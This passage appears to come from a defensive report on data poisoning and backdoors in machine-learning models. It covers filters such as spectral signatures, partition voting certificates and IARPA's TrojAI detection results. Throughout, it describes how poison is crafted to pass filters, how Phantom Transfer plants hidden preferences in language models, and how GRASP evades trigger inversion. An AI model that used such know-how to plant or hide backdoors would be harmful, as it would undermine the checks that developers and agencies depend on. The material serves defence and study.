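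Hershkovitz describes the Pravda network as a Russian-linked influence network that has placed manipulated content in open sources, including several language editions of Wikipedia. He writes that this content may end up in training data or reach users through retrieval. Only the first route is data poisoning in the sense of altered training data. If developers train on a false page, it influences the model's parameters, and that influence can remain after the page is gone. In retrieval, a chatbot searches for pages when a user asks a question and adds them to its input. A false page can then distort the answer without changing the parameters, and the problem goes away once the operator blocks the page.

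A chatbot that repeats a Pravda claim and cites a Pravda page is therefore evidence of a retrieval problem. A tester looking for a training effect would turn off search and ask again, preferably also asking an older version of the model trained before the pages appeared. Even if only the newer model repeated the claim, it could have learned the claim from other sites that carried the same story. Hershkovitz is right to say "may", because the network's opportunity to poison training data does not prove that it changed any model.

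## Can poisoned data be filtered out or made harmless in training?

An analyst could recheck every label in the launcher finder's collection and still miss clean-label poison, so developers need defences that don't rely on people spotting it. Li and colleagues sort poisoning defences by whether they act before training, during training or on the finished model. Before training, developers can check where their data came from and remove suspicious-looking examples. During training, they can limit how far any one example changes the model, or split the data among many models so that a few poisoned examples provably can't change the result.

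### Checking where data came from

A cryptographic hash turns a file into a short code, and changing even one pixel of a picture gives a different code. If the compilers of a dataset publish each picture's hash beside its web address, a downloader can hash the file it receives and reject any that doesn't match. This stops an attacker who buys a lapsed domain and replaces its pictures, as long as the attacker can't also alter the published list. The check also rejects some harmless pictures, because a website that resizes its pictures changes their hashes too.

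Hashes don't help if the data were already false when the publisher hashed them, as when someone edits a Wikipedia page just before a snapshot. Developers have to assume the data were sound at that moment.

Records of who took each picture and who labelled it give that assumption some support. Developers can use them to cap the number of examples they accept from any one outsider. If a contributor later turns out to be hostile, they can also remove everything that contributor supplied and retrain. Hershkovitz wants government agencies to require such controls while people are building datasets and models, not only at deployment. His goal is only to know where data came from, how it entered the system and how much confidence it deserves. He also advises agencies to assume that some poison will get through. That seems right for text from the web, because even a perfect record of its origin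 would often lead to an anonymous author.

### Removing examples that stand out

Filters depend on poisoned examples being measurably different from clean ones. The simplest filter is outlier removal, in which developers average the features of all examples with the same label and discard those farthest from the average. This catches crude poison, but the average includes the poisoned examples, so enough of them can pull the average towards themselves.

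Activation clustering uses the numbers that a trained network computes internally for each example. For each label, the developers split the examples into two groups according to how similar these numbers are, and treat a small group far from the rest as suspect. If the opponent has labelled launchers under striped tarpaulins "no launcher", those crops may form such a group. However, a class with no poisoned examples may also split in two, for example into desert and snow images.

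Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a filter that gives every example a score:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each label, take each example's features from a late layer of the network and subtract the average for that label.
3. Find the direction v along which these centred features vary most. (Put the features in a matrix with one row per example, and v is its top right singular vector.)
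4. Score each example by the square of its position along v, which is ((features − average) · v)².
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples expected, and train a new network on the rest.

The method works if v points from the clean examples towards the poisoned ones. To see when it does, let ε be the poisoned share of a class and Δ the difference between the average features of its clean and poisoned examples. A covariance matrix Σ records how much the features vary in every direction. For the mixed class it is

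Σ = (1 − ε) · Σ_clean + ε · Σ_poison + ε(1 − ε) · ΔΔᵀ

The first two terms are the variation within each group. The last term comes from the difference between the groups' averages. It adds ε(1 − ε) · ‖Δ‖² to the variance in the direction of Δ and nothing in directions at right angles to it.

Suppose 5,000 crops are labelled "no launcher" and the opponent planted 100 of them, so ε is 0.02. Suppose also that the variance within each group is at most 1 in every direction, and that the two groups' averages are 17.3 units apart. The last term then adds 0.02 × 0.98 × 300, or about 5.9, to the variance along Δ. No direction at right angles to Δ has a variance above 1, so v lies close to Δ. The clean crops' scores average about 1, and the planted crops' scores average about 290.

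The distance of 17.3 comes from a lemma in the paper. If the variance within each group is at most σ², the method separates the groups whenever ‖Δ‖² is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share. Tran and colleagues didn't try to optimise the 6, so it isn't a sharp limit. The lemma requires a larger distance when poison is rarer. With σ = 1, it requires 7.7 units for a poisoned share of 10% and 77 units for a share of 0.1%.

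Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. The trigger was a small mark, in some cases a single coloured pixel. These are their two hand-made attacks:

| False label | Poisoned images added | Attack success before | Poisoned images left | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planes as "bird" | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% |
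| Planes as "bird" | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% |
| Cars as "cat" | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% |
| Cars as "cat" | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% |

The filter left fewer poisoned images behind when the attacker had added more of them, which is consistent with the formula. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed between 92% and 93%. The filter also worked when Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a more varied class called "pets". It failed on raw pixels, where the trigger is a faint signal. A trained network amplifies that signal because the trigger predicts the false label so well.

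To catch 250 poisoned images without knowing which class they are in, the developers would have to remove 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total, nearly all of them clean. CIFAR-10 has enough images to spare that many, but a military archive may have only a few pictures of a rare vehicle. Valid pictures of something new can also look like outliers.

The attacks in these tests used false labels and a visible trigger. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tried the filter on correctly labelled poison with no visible trigger. The testers made detection easier by specifying which class to examine. Of the 800 images examined, 100 were poisoned, and the filter selected 135. For most pairs of classes it selected no poisoned images, and in the best case it selected about half of the 100. A random choice of 135 images would have included about 17. The features of the poisoned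 and clean images overlapped, so Δ was small and v pointed in a different direction.

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the filter to models of computer code, reports that every attack tested succeeded 100% of the time, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned.

### Poison designed to pass the filter

An attacker who knows how the filter works can design poisoned data to pass it. If the developers discard every example more than 10 units from the class average, the attacker looks for the most harmful example at a distance of 9.9. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang developed attacks of this kind in a paper first released in 2018. According to *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), Koh and colleagues showed that such attacks can beat poisoning defences on simple classification tasks.

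Draganov and colleagues found much the same for language models. Their poisoned examples are short, ordinary-looking answers to everyday instructions, and none openly mentions the attacker's target. A model fine-tuned on them comes to favour that target, for example Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The researchers asked each model 50 versions of "Name your favourite ..." and counted how often it named the target. Models fine-tuned on clean data almost never did.

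The researchers tried 11 defences that act on the data. One used a language model as a judge to read the examples and flag suspicious ones. Even when the researchers told the judge exactly how the attack worked and what its target was, it flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples. Without that information, it flagged at most 1.2% of them, compared with 7.8% of a clean dataset. The judge could detect some kinds of poisoning, since it flagged every poisoned example in a standard backdoor dataset with an odd trigger word.

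The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target after fine-tuning on data that had gone through each defence:

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a random 10% (for comparison) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Judge that knows the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrase every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
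| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on this very poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

With only 50 questions, differences of about 10 points may be due to chance. Paraphrasing more than halved the attack's success on this model for three of the four targets, which is more than the marginal effect Draganov and colleagues describe. It reduced the attack's success less on the larger GPT-4.1, and no defence worked for every target.

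Unless stated otherwise, every example in the fine-tuning set was poisoned in these results, so a filter that removes 6% of the set leaves only poisoned examples. Spectral signatures and activation clustering look for a minority that differs from the rest, and here there may have been no clean majority to compare it with. The attack's success also depended more on the poisoned share than on the number of poisoned examples, unlike the backdoor that took 250 documents at every model size. Phantom Transfer is therefore most relevant to a developer who takes a whole fine-tuning set from one supplier. For that developer, knowing the supplier is probably a better defence than reading the data. A version of the attack with a trigger, in which half the examples were clean, also survived both the informed judge and paraphrasing.

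### Limiting the influence of each example

Developers who can't find the poison can try to weaken it. For each example, training computes a gradient g, a list of numbers that shows how to change the model's parameters to reduce the loss on that example. Gradient clipping puts a cap C on its length:

clipped gradient = g · min(1, C / ‖g‖)

In the example of the clinic that fits a line to doses of 5 mg per point, the false record (score 10, dose zero) has a gradient about 1,005 units long at the correct line. A genuine record with a score of 5 that the line misses by 1 mg has a gradient about 10 units long. With a cap of 10, both records influence the line equally. The clinic's model then predicts 49.8 mg for a patient with a score of 10, compared with 37.2 mg under ordinary least squares. Huber regression resisted the warfarin poisoning for a similar reason.

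Clipping alone is less effective against a backdoor. In the toy launcher finder, it reduces how much each planted crop changes v, the weight on the striped tarpaulin, but the clean crops still don't move v in the opposite direction.

Differential privacy adds random noise to the clipped gradients at each step. Its original purpose was to hide whether a particular person's record was in the training data. It guarantees that, for any outcome S of training,

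probability of S with one extra example ≤ eᵃ · probability of S without it

where a smaller a means more noise and a stronger guarantee. (Practical versions allow a small chance of failure.) Let S be a model that misses the launcher at one particular base, and say this has a 0.1% chance without poison. With a = 1, one poisoned example can raise the chance to at most 0.27%. For k examples the factor is e to the power ka, so five can raise it to almost 15%, and for 250 the formula sets no useful limit.

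The noise also lowers accuracy, most of all on rare cases. Suppose the developers train the launcher finder for 10,000 steps on batches of 10 crops, and 1% of the crops are planted. Each planted crop can push v by at most C, so the pushes add up to at most 1,000C. Random noise partly cancels out, so noise of size C per step adds up to only about C × √10,000, or 100C, which is too little to hide the backdoor. Noise of size 10C per step would add up to about 1,000C, enough to match the planted crops. But if 1% of the crops show snow, their pushes also add up to at most 1,000C, so the same noise would hide much of what the model could learn about snow.

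### Rewriting the training text

Another option for text is to rewrite each example before training. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) had a language model rewrite every fine-tuning example, each time giving it a few harmless examples on similar subjects to guide the wording. Rewriting may remove a trigger phrase or turn a harmful answer into a harmless one, provided the poison is in words that the rewriter changes.

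The experiments covered five known backdoor attacks on four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. An attack succeeded if the trigger made the model comply with a harmful request. The run times are for one attack on the largest model and include rewriting, fine-tuning and testing.

| Defence | Average attack success | Run time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 4.7 minutes |
| Rewriting guided by harmless examples | 30.7% | 6.5 minutes |
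| Rewriting without examples | 40.2% | 5.3 minutes |
| CROW, which changes the fine-tuning method | 68.6% | 9.2 minutes |
| CleanGen, which checks the model's words as it writes | 49.0% | 33.7 minutes |

Rewriting didn't seem to harm the models. When Halloran and Bhatt fine-tuned all four models on a rewritten version of a clean instruction set, average scores on seven standard benchmarks stayed the same or rose slightly. Those benchmarks test general knowledge and reasoning, so they would not show whether the rewriter had changed a date or a unit's name in an intelligence report.

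Guided rewriting also helped against poison without a trigger. In one test, 2% of the 5,000 fine-tuning examples were malicious. Fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B complied with from 2.1% to 72.0% without rewriting, and to 33.4% with it.

This is a real improvement for little computation, but it leaves nearly a third of backdoor attempts successful, and an attacker whose trigger fails once can usually try again. The paper also proves that guided rewriting is more likely to give harmless text than unguided rewriting, which doesn't establish that either is safe. All five attacks were older than the defence, so none of them was adapted to it. Phantom Transfer partly survived a plain paraphrase, and a poisoner who expected rewriting would presumably choose an attack of that sort. (Leidos, a US defence contractor where Halloran works, funded the research.)

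### Splitting the data and taking a vote

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a prediction, including attacks not yet invented. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain a certificate by dividing the training data among many models. A hash of each example determines which model trains on it. To classify a new input, the developers run all the models and take the most common answer.

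Suppose 250 models look at a picture of a vehicle, and 161 answer "truck", 60 answer "tank" and 29 give other answers. An attacker who inserts or deletes one training example affects only one model. At worst, that model switches from "truck" to "tank", which narrows the gap by two votes. After 50 such changes the count is 111 to 110, and the answer is still "truck". The attacker needs a 51st change to win. In general, the limit is

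certified changes = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

with one vote less in the gap if the runner-up would win a tie.

Altering an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because its new hash may assign it to a different model. The hash must depend only on the example itself. If developers instead assigned examples in order, one insertion would shift all the later ones and could affect every model. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sorted the examples and fixed the random seeds.

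Developers don't need any clean data to use this method. If their data differ from the original by at most 50 insertions or deletions, a vote of 161 to 60 proves that the original data would have given the same answer. As *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, the guarantee extends to backdoors, as long as the trigger doesn't also fool models trained on clean data. But the guarantee only covers whether the answer would change, and the answer could still be wrong even if 161 models agree on it.

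The method is costly because each model sees so little data. Levine and Feizi report these results for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10:

| Number of models | Images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated for half the test images | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 75 minutes |
| 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 145 minutes |
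| 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None | 300 minutes |

The undefended network that Tran and colleagues trained on the same images was 92.7% accurate. It was a different network, so the comparison is rough, but the defence probably lowers accuracy by 20 points or more. With 250 models, the limit for the typical image is 5 changes, far below the 50 in the truck example. Using more models raises the highest possible limit but makes each model worse, so their votes are more divided. Each new picture must also go through all 250 models. Split among that many models, the launcher finder's 8,000 training crops would give each one only 32.

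Easier tasks do much better. On handwritten digits, 1,200 models tolerated 448 changes for half the test images, and the vote was 95.9% accurate.

The defence also loses much less accuracy if the attacker can change only labels. All the models can then learn general features from the full set of pictures, and the developers need to split only the labels. With 1,000 models, this version was 89.0% accurate on CIFAR-10, and for half the test images it tolerated 392 false labels. An agency that trusts its own satellite pictures but pays contractors to label them is in roughly this position.

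*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets larger limits by using each example in several models in a structured way. Better voting schemes may not add much more. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a model needs n clean examples to be accurate, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned ones in a training set of N. With 50,000 examples and a model that needs 1,000, the limit would be on the order of 50. The paper proves the conjecture only in some cases. If it holds in general, partitioning is already close to the best possible defence, and improving it requires models that learn from fewer examples.

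### Certificates for generated text

Pretrained language models suit this method because they need few examples to learn a new task. But they write one token at a time, and each token affects the ones after it, so a certificate for the tenth token means little if an attacker can change the third. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have all the models vote on each token before any of them continues. They certify both "stability", which means that an attacker can't change any token, and "validity", which means that an attacker can't cause a particular harmful output. Validity is often more useful, since many changes of wording are harmless.

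The largest test divided 50,000 examples of software tool use among 500 copies of a model with a billion parameters, and each copy was fine-tuned on its 100 examples. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 training examples to make the system call a different tool. That is 0.5% of the data and about the highest number possible with 500 votes. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. An answer took 150 seconds on a single graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model, though the copies could run in parallel with enough processors.

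The limits were much smaller for data that teach a model which answers people prefer. Ghitu and Wicker used 20 copies for these data, so even a unanimous vote can tolerate only 9 changes. With the basic voting method, an attacker making one change could not alter roughly the first six tokens of an average answer. With nine changes, the guarantee covered half a token or less on average. Open-ended text has many acceptable next words, which splits the vote. The validity limits covered more tokens. Even with nine changes, an attacker could not force the first eight or nine tokens of a chosen harmful answer.

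The certificate applies only to the fine-tuning data. It doesn't cover the pretraining attack in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, and the closeness of that number to the limit of 249 is a coincidence. All 500 copies start from the same pretrained model, so if that model has a backdoor, they may all vote for the attacker's answer. To certify pretraining in this way, a developer would have to pretrain hundreds of separate models, each on a small fraction of the text.

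Attacks on fine-tuning data vary widely in size. PoisonForge mixed 10 poisoned examples with 1,000 clean ones. A voting defence certified to tolerate 10 insertions needs at least 21 models, each trained on about 48 examples, and a unanimous vote, but the models are unlikely to all write the same poem. Phantom Transfer poisoned whole datasets, which is far more than any certified defence can tolerate.

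Voting can still help where the proof no longer applies. Ghitu and Wicker ran a known attack that altered 10% of the preference data to make a model bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla. In the worst case, it succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% against the vote of 20. One likely reason is that the data is split among the models, so each trains on only a twentieth of the poisoned examples. However, the attack was not designed to beat a vote, and 10% of the data is more than enough to reach all 20 models.

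## Can a finished model be checked for a hidden backdoor?

Filtering, clipping and voting all need access to the training data or control over training. An agency that buys its launcher finder from a contractor, or downloads one, may have neither, so it has to examine the finished model. Testing the model on ordinary images won't reveal a backdoor.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence community, started a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to work on this problem. IARPA calls a backdoor a trojan. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the final account of the programme's results.

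### How TrojAI tested detectors

NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models and planted backdoors in about half of them. The models ranged from tiny networks that check PDF files for malware to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Others classified images, found objects in pictures, analysed text or steered an agent through a simulated world. In one round, a backdoored agent normally walked to a green square, but if it saw a cross-shaped patch of lava, it walked into the lava.

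For each round, NIST published some labelled models for the research teams to learn from and kept the rest hidden. The teams submitted their detectors, and NIST ran them on the hidden models using machines with no network connection. Each detector had to estimate the probability that a model contained a backdoor. Most rounds also had a second hidden set, which showed whether teams had tuned their detectors to the first one through repeated submissions.

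NIST first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which is the average of

−log(probability the detector gave to the right answer)

A detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69, and the target in early rounds was half that. The penalty for confident mistakes is severe. A detector that gives a backdoored model a 1% chance of having a backdoor scores 4.6 on that model. Teams learned to avoid extreme answers, which improved their scores without making their detectors any better at finding backdoors. NIST later switched to AUC, which depends only on how well a detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones.

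When backdoored models are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its AUC is high, as with rare targets in satellite images. If a detector flags 90% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones, nine in ten of its alarms are correct in a TrojAI round, where half the models have backdoors. On a public site where one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, fewer than one in 100 of its alarms would be correct.

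A detector can also mistake a badly trained model for an attacked one, since both give wrong answers. NIST therefore trained its models to be accurate and to resist adversarial examples as far as was reasonable. This made the test fairer, but detectors may raise more false alarms on models not trained this way.

### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for traces of a backdoor in the model's parameters, without running the model on any input. It has four steps:

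1. Collect models similar to the suspect, some clean and some with known backdoors.
2. Summarise each layer's weights with numbers such as the mean, the largest value and the singular values (which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions).
3. Train an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, to tell the two groups apart by these numbers.
4. Compute the same numbers for the suspect model and run the classifier on them.

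This is fast. One team's detector took about ten minutes to scan all the models in the PDF malware round.

A team from the University of California San Diego explained why some backdoors leave a trace in a model's weights. In many image classifiers, the last layer computes a weighted sum of features for each class. A backdoor has to send every picture with the trigger to the attacker's class, whatever else the picture shows. A much wider range of features must therefore count towards that class than towards the others, which gives it unusually large positive weights. The team added up the weights for each class and tested whether one total was an outlier. This test would not help with the launcher finder, because it has only two classes and neither of two totals can be an outlier.

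Another difficulty is that a network's neurons can be reordered without changing its answers, so the same weight may serve different functions in two separately trained models. One team sorted each layer's weights by size to address this, which raised the detection AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Sorting made detection worse on some models that had started from the same pretrained network, where the neurons already lined up.

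A backdoor is much easier to detect when the original model is available for comparison. If a contractor fine-tuned a public model, the agency can subtract the public model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and look for odd patterns in the difference. Without the original, large models are especially hard to check, because a backdoor can be spread over many small changes. In one comparison using the same dataset, detection accuracy fell as the models grew.

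### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion searches for an input change that would activate the backdoor. For the launcher finder, the defender takes clean crops that show launchers and looks for a small patch that makes the model answer "no launcher" on all of them. Write p for the patch's colours and m for a mask that is 1 where the patch covers the crop and 0 elsewhere. The search chooses p and m to minimise

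average loss(f((1 − m) · x + m · p), "no launcher") + λ · size of m

The first term is low when the patch produces the wrong answer. The second penalises large patches, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The defender starts with an arbitrary patch and uses gradients to improve it step by step, much as training improves a model's parameters. The defender repeats the search for every other wrong answer the attacker might have wanted. If an unusually small patch works on nearly every crop, the model probably has a backdoor.

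Scanning a finished model for a backdoor requires some clean inputs and a lot of computation. In one competition round on object-detection models, teams had 10 minutes per model, but several existing scanners took 50 hours on average. A team led by Purdue University reduced this to a few hundred seconds by stopping unpromising searches early.

Text needs a different search because there is nothing halfway between two words. The Purdue team let the search use a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary, then gradually narrowed the mixture to a single word.

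For language models, BAIT searches for the attacker's response instead of the trigger. If an attacker has trained a model to answer "Michael! He is the best!" when it sees a trigger, then appending "Michael" to many harmless prompts will tend to make the model produce the rest of that sentence. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token and looks for continuations that the model gives unusually high probability across prompts. It probably wouldn't work on a backdoor whose response varies.

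The table shows the highest AUC that Reese and colleagues give for each approach in the later rounds:

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | 0.99 | Not listed |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Agent in a fixed lava maze, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
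| Agent in random lava mazes, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.97 | Not listed |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic, early 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | Not listed | 1.00 |

In the image and text rounds from 2020 to January 2022, the best trigger-inversion results ranged from 0.91 to 0.95. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially on larger models. The table only partly supports this, because weight analysis did better on the September 2022 images, and the trigger-inversion results cover only rounds where the methods performed acceptably.

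An attacker who expects trigger inversion can also make it fail. Researchers in the programme built an attack called GRASP, which changes how the model responds to inputs close to the trigger so that gradients no longer guide the search to the trigger. GRASP evaded gradient-based detection, and the backdoor still worked.

### When the detector meets unfamiliar models

A backdoor detector is usually a trained model whose inputs are other models, so it can suffer from distribution shift too. NIST tested this by running detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. One team's detectors did well in round 3 but poorly on rounds 2 and 4, and another team's did well in round 4 but poorly on the two earlier rounds. A third team's detectors transferred better with each round, and by round 4 some of them also did well on round 2 and reasonably on round 3.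 All three rounds used the same task, so these were mild shifts.

Some detectors didn't even transfer to hidden models from their own round. Three early submissions by one team in round 4 scored very well on the published models and poorly on both hidden sets. Scores on the two hidden sets were similar, so there was no sign that teams had tuned their detectors to the first set.

More varied models also made backdoors harder to detect. The object detectors in the August 2022 round came from one dataset and two network designs, while the February 2023 round used several datasets and three designs. One weight classifier's AUC fell from 0.96 in August to about 0.5 in February, no better than guessing, even though the team had retrained it on models from the new round. The best trigger-inversion result fell only from 0.96 to 0.93.

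SRI International, a research institute, built one of the exceptions, a detector that checks how strongly each part of an agent's view affects its decisions. Seeing lava makes a clean agent turn away, but may not have that effect on a backdoored one. The detector had an AUC of 0.99 on agents from the fixed maze and, with no further tuning, 0.98 on agents from the random mazes. It may have carried over because both rounds planted the same kind of misbehaviour. Moving methods to another field was harder. Reese and colleagues report that methods for images often failed on text until the teams had substantially reworked them.

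### Backdoors that nobody planted

Trigger inversion sometimes finds a small patch that reliably changes a clean model's answer. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans" and trace them to shortcuts that a model learns from its training data, such as associating cows with grass.

Suppose the launcher finder's archive contains many photos of empty sites with a white calibration panel on the ground, but none of a launcher near a panel. The model may learn that a panel means "no launcher". An opponent who discovers this can hide a launcher by putting a panel beside it, which works just as well as the striped tarpaulin and doesn't require touching the training data. A scan would find the panel, but a check of where the images came from would find nothing wrong.

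The Purdue team's Ex-Ray method tries to tell planted triggers from natural ones. It works out which internal features distinguish two classes in clean images, then checks which features the recovered trigger changes. If they are largely the same, the trigger is probably natural. For example, if two people differ only in their noses, a "trigger" that turns one into the other by changing the nose is the ordinary difference between them. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of three existing scanners by 2% to 41%.

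Ex-Ray would probably misjudge the calibration panel, though. The panel has no meaningful connection to either class, but it does distinguish them in this archive, so Ex-Ray would classify it as natural. That is correct about the panel's origin, but a team that dismissed the alarm as a result would leave the weakness in place. Whether someone planted a trigger matters for deciding whether to trust the contractor, but much less for deciding whether the model is safe to use.

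Backdoor defence might also help with drift. A scanner that finds a natural trojan has found a shortcut feature, and removing that feature might make the model more accurate where the shortcut fails. Reese and colleagues say that some of their methods can help find and fix such flaws. However, TrojAI scored repairs by attack success and performance on ordinary test data, which don't measure whether a repaired model performs better under distribution shift.

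### Repairing a model

If a scan finds a backdoor, the owner may want to repair the model instead of discarding it. The programme's measure of success was

fidelity = (share of attack success removed) × (share of ordinary accuracy kept)

A repair that cuts attack success from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81% has a fidelity of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

One way to limit the damage is to reject suspicious inputs. SRI trained a network to compare a model's internal activity on each new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures, and to refuse pictures that looked poisoned. This method had a fidelity of 0.79 on image classifiers. A version that corrected the internal activity instead of refusing the picture did better, at 0.97 in the results table and 0.94 in the text. SRI trained the network on 144 backdoored traffic-sign models with patch triggers, so the result is weak evidence about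 other kinds of trigger.

Another defence is to purify inputs, for example by blurring each picture slightly. This relies on the trigger being a fine pattern, which a blur smears out. Attackers have also made triggers from broad, faint changes across the whole picture, which a blur would leave mostly intact.

The third way is to correct the model. In selective amnesia, the defender retrains it on clean pictures with random labels to erase both the backdoor and the model's ability to do its task, then trains it on the task again with a small set of correct labels. Pruning weights is simpler, but it had a fidelity of only 0.52 in the image round. It also left clean models only 51% accurate, so pruning them as a precaution would have badly damaged them.

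Language models were much harder to repair. These are three entries from a December 2024 leaderboard. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

| Entry | Attack success after repair | MMLU | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fidelity | 66.3% | 57.8% | 0.52 |
| Second-highest fidelity | 58.6% | 52.3% | 0.51 |
| Lowest attack success | 40.5% | 25.1% | 0.30 |

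A program that did nothing would have scored about 0.43, so the best score is less impressive than it looks. Clean models count fully towards fidelity as long as they keep their ordinary performance, and the published averages imply that 9 of the 21 models were clean. The scores also imply that attack success was roughly 80% before repair and that the highest-scoring entry reduced it by less than a fifth. The entry that reduced it most, by about half, also lowered the models' MMLU accuracy to chance level.

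One reason may be that backdoors use some of the same components as normal behaviour. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models of up to 24 billion parameters with a backdoor that makes them switch language. They identified the ten attention heads (components that pass information between words) most involved in processing the trigger, and the ten most involved in choosing the output language in normal use. Depending on the model, three to six heads appeared on both lists. Removing the shared heads would probably damage the model's ordinary use of language.

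Reese and colleagues call completely removing a backdoor an unsolved problem because the model's owner can't be certain that nothing remains. NIST could measure attack success after a repair only because it had planted the triggers. An owner who doesn't know the trigger can't run that test, and an owner who has recovered a trigger by inversion can test only that trigger.

### Can scanners cope with language models?

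Reese and colleagues call large language models a security crisis. They argue that traditional detection is "obsolete and computationally infeasible" because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be based on abstract ideas or the course of a conversation. Yet two teams had a perfect AUC in the April 2024 language-model round.

The round was easier than the problem they describe. Each backdoor had a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed response, and NIST included a backdoored model only if its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. With only 12 hidden test models, a somewhat weaker detector could also have ranked them perfectly. BAIT's average AUC of 0.98 on 125 models, including three closed models from OpenAI, is better evidence, but those backdoors also had fixed responses.

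Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner (2026) lets a model write freely and searches the output for pieces of a trigger that the model has memorised. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produce a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner also recovered a working trigger in most of six models trained to write insecure code, whose responses vary. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models probably have.

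The scanner depends on the trigger appearing in text that the model writes. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checked this on a model whose trigger was a style of writing, obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional world, rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 freely written passages was related to the backdoor. This tested only one backdoor and not the whole scanner, but it supports the worry about abstract triggers.

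In *ToxScreen* (2026), three methods based on gradient search, the basis of trigger inversion on images, never recovered the planted trigger. They instead found general-purpose strings that made the model comply with harmful requests, much like mistaking an adversarial patch for a backdoor in an image model. Testing a list of candidate strings and ranking them by attack success rate did recover the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but this only helps if the trigger is on the list.

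Weight analysis has made more progress on small models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that needs no inputs and no other backdoored models for comparison. It ranks every token in the vocabulary, and in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. When the attacker used clean data to retrain the layers that the method analyses, the method still succeeded in 10 of 12 cases. In eight models trained with a penalty meant to hide the trigger, other tokens ranked above it overall. The models had only about 360 million parameters, so these results don't contradict the finding that large models are harder to check.

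An agency checking a mid-sized language model therefore has a fair chance of finding a fixed phrase that triggers a fixed response. A scan that finds nothing is much weaker evidence against a trigger based on a topic or writing style. Even for the simplest kind of backdoor, Microsoft's scanner missed 5 of the 41 backdoored models.

Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a dedicated red team or certification body to test models before they enter critical systems, and keep investing in research on new defences. They advise against relying on any single safeguard, and want organisations to vet data sources, check where models came from, filter inputs during use and monitor models for odd behaviour. Knowing a model's origin also helps with scanning. If the contractor has to name the public model it started from, and the agency can get a trusted copy, the agency can look for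 a backdoor in what the contractor changed. This comparison can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the public model.

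## What does worst-case perturbation testing measure?

Trigger inversion searches for one patch that works on nearly every image, whereas a worst-case perturbation test searches for a separate change to each image. In ordinary models that nobody has tampered with, the test nearly always finds a change that causes a misclassification. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for models built to resist such changes, includes one ordinary network for comparison. That network classifies 94.78% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10 correctly, but its accuracy falls to 0.0% when a tester may shift every colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255.

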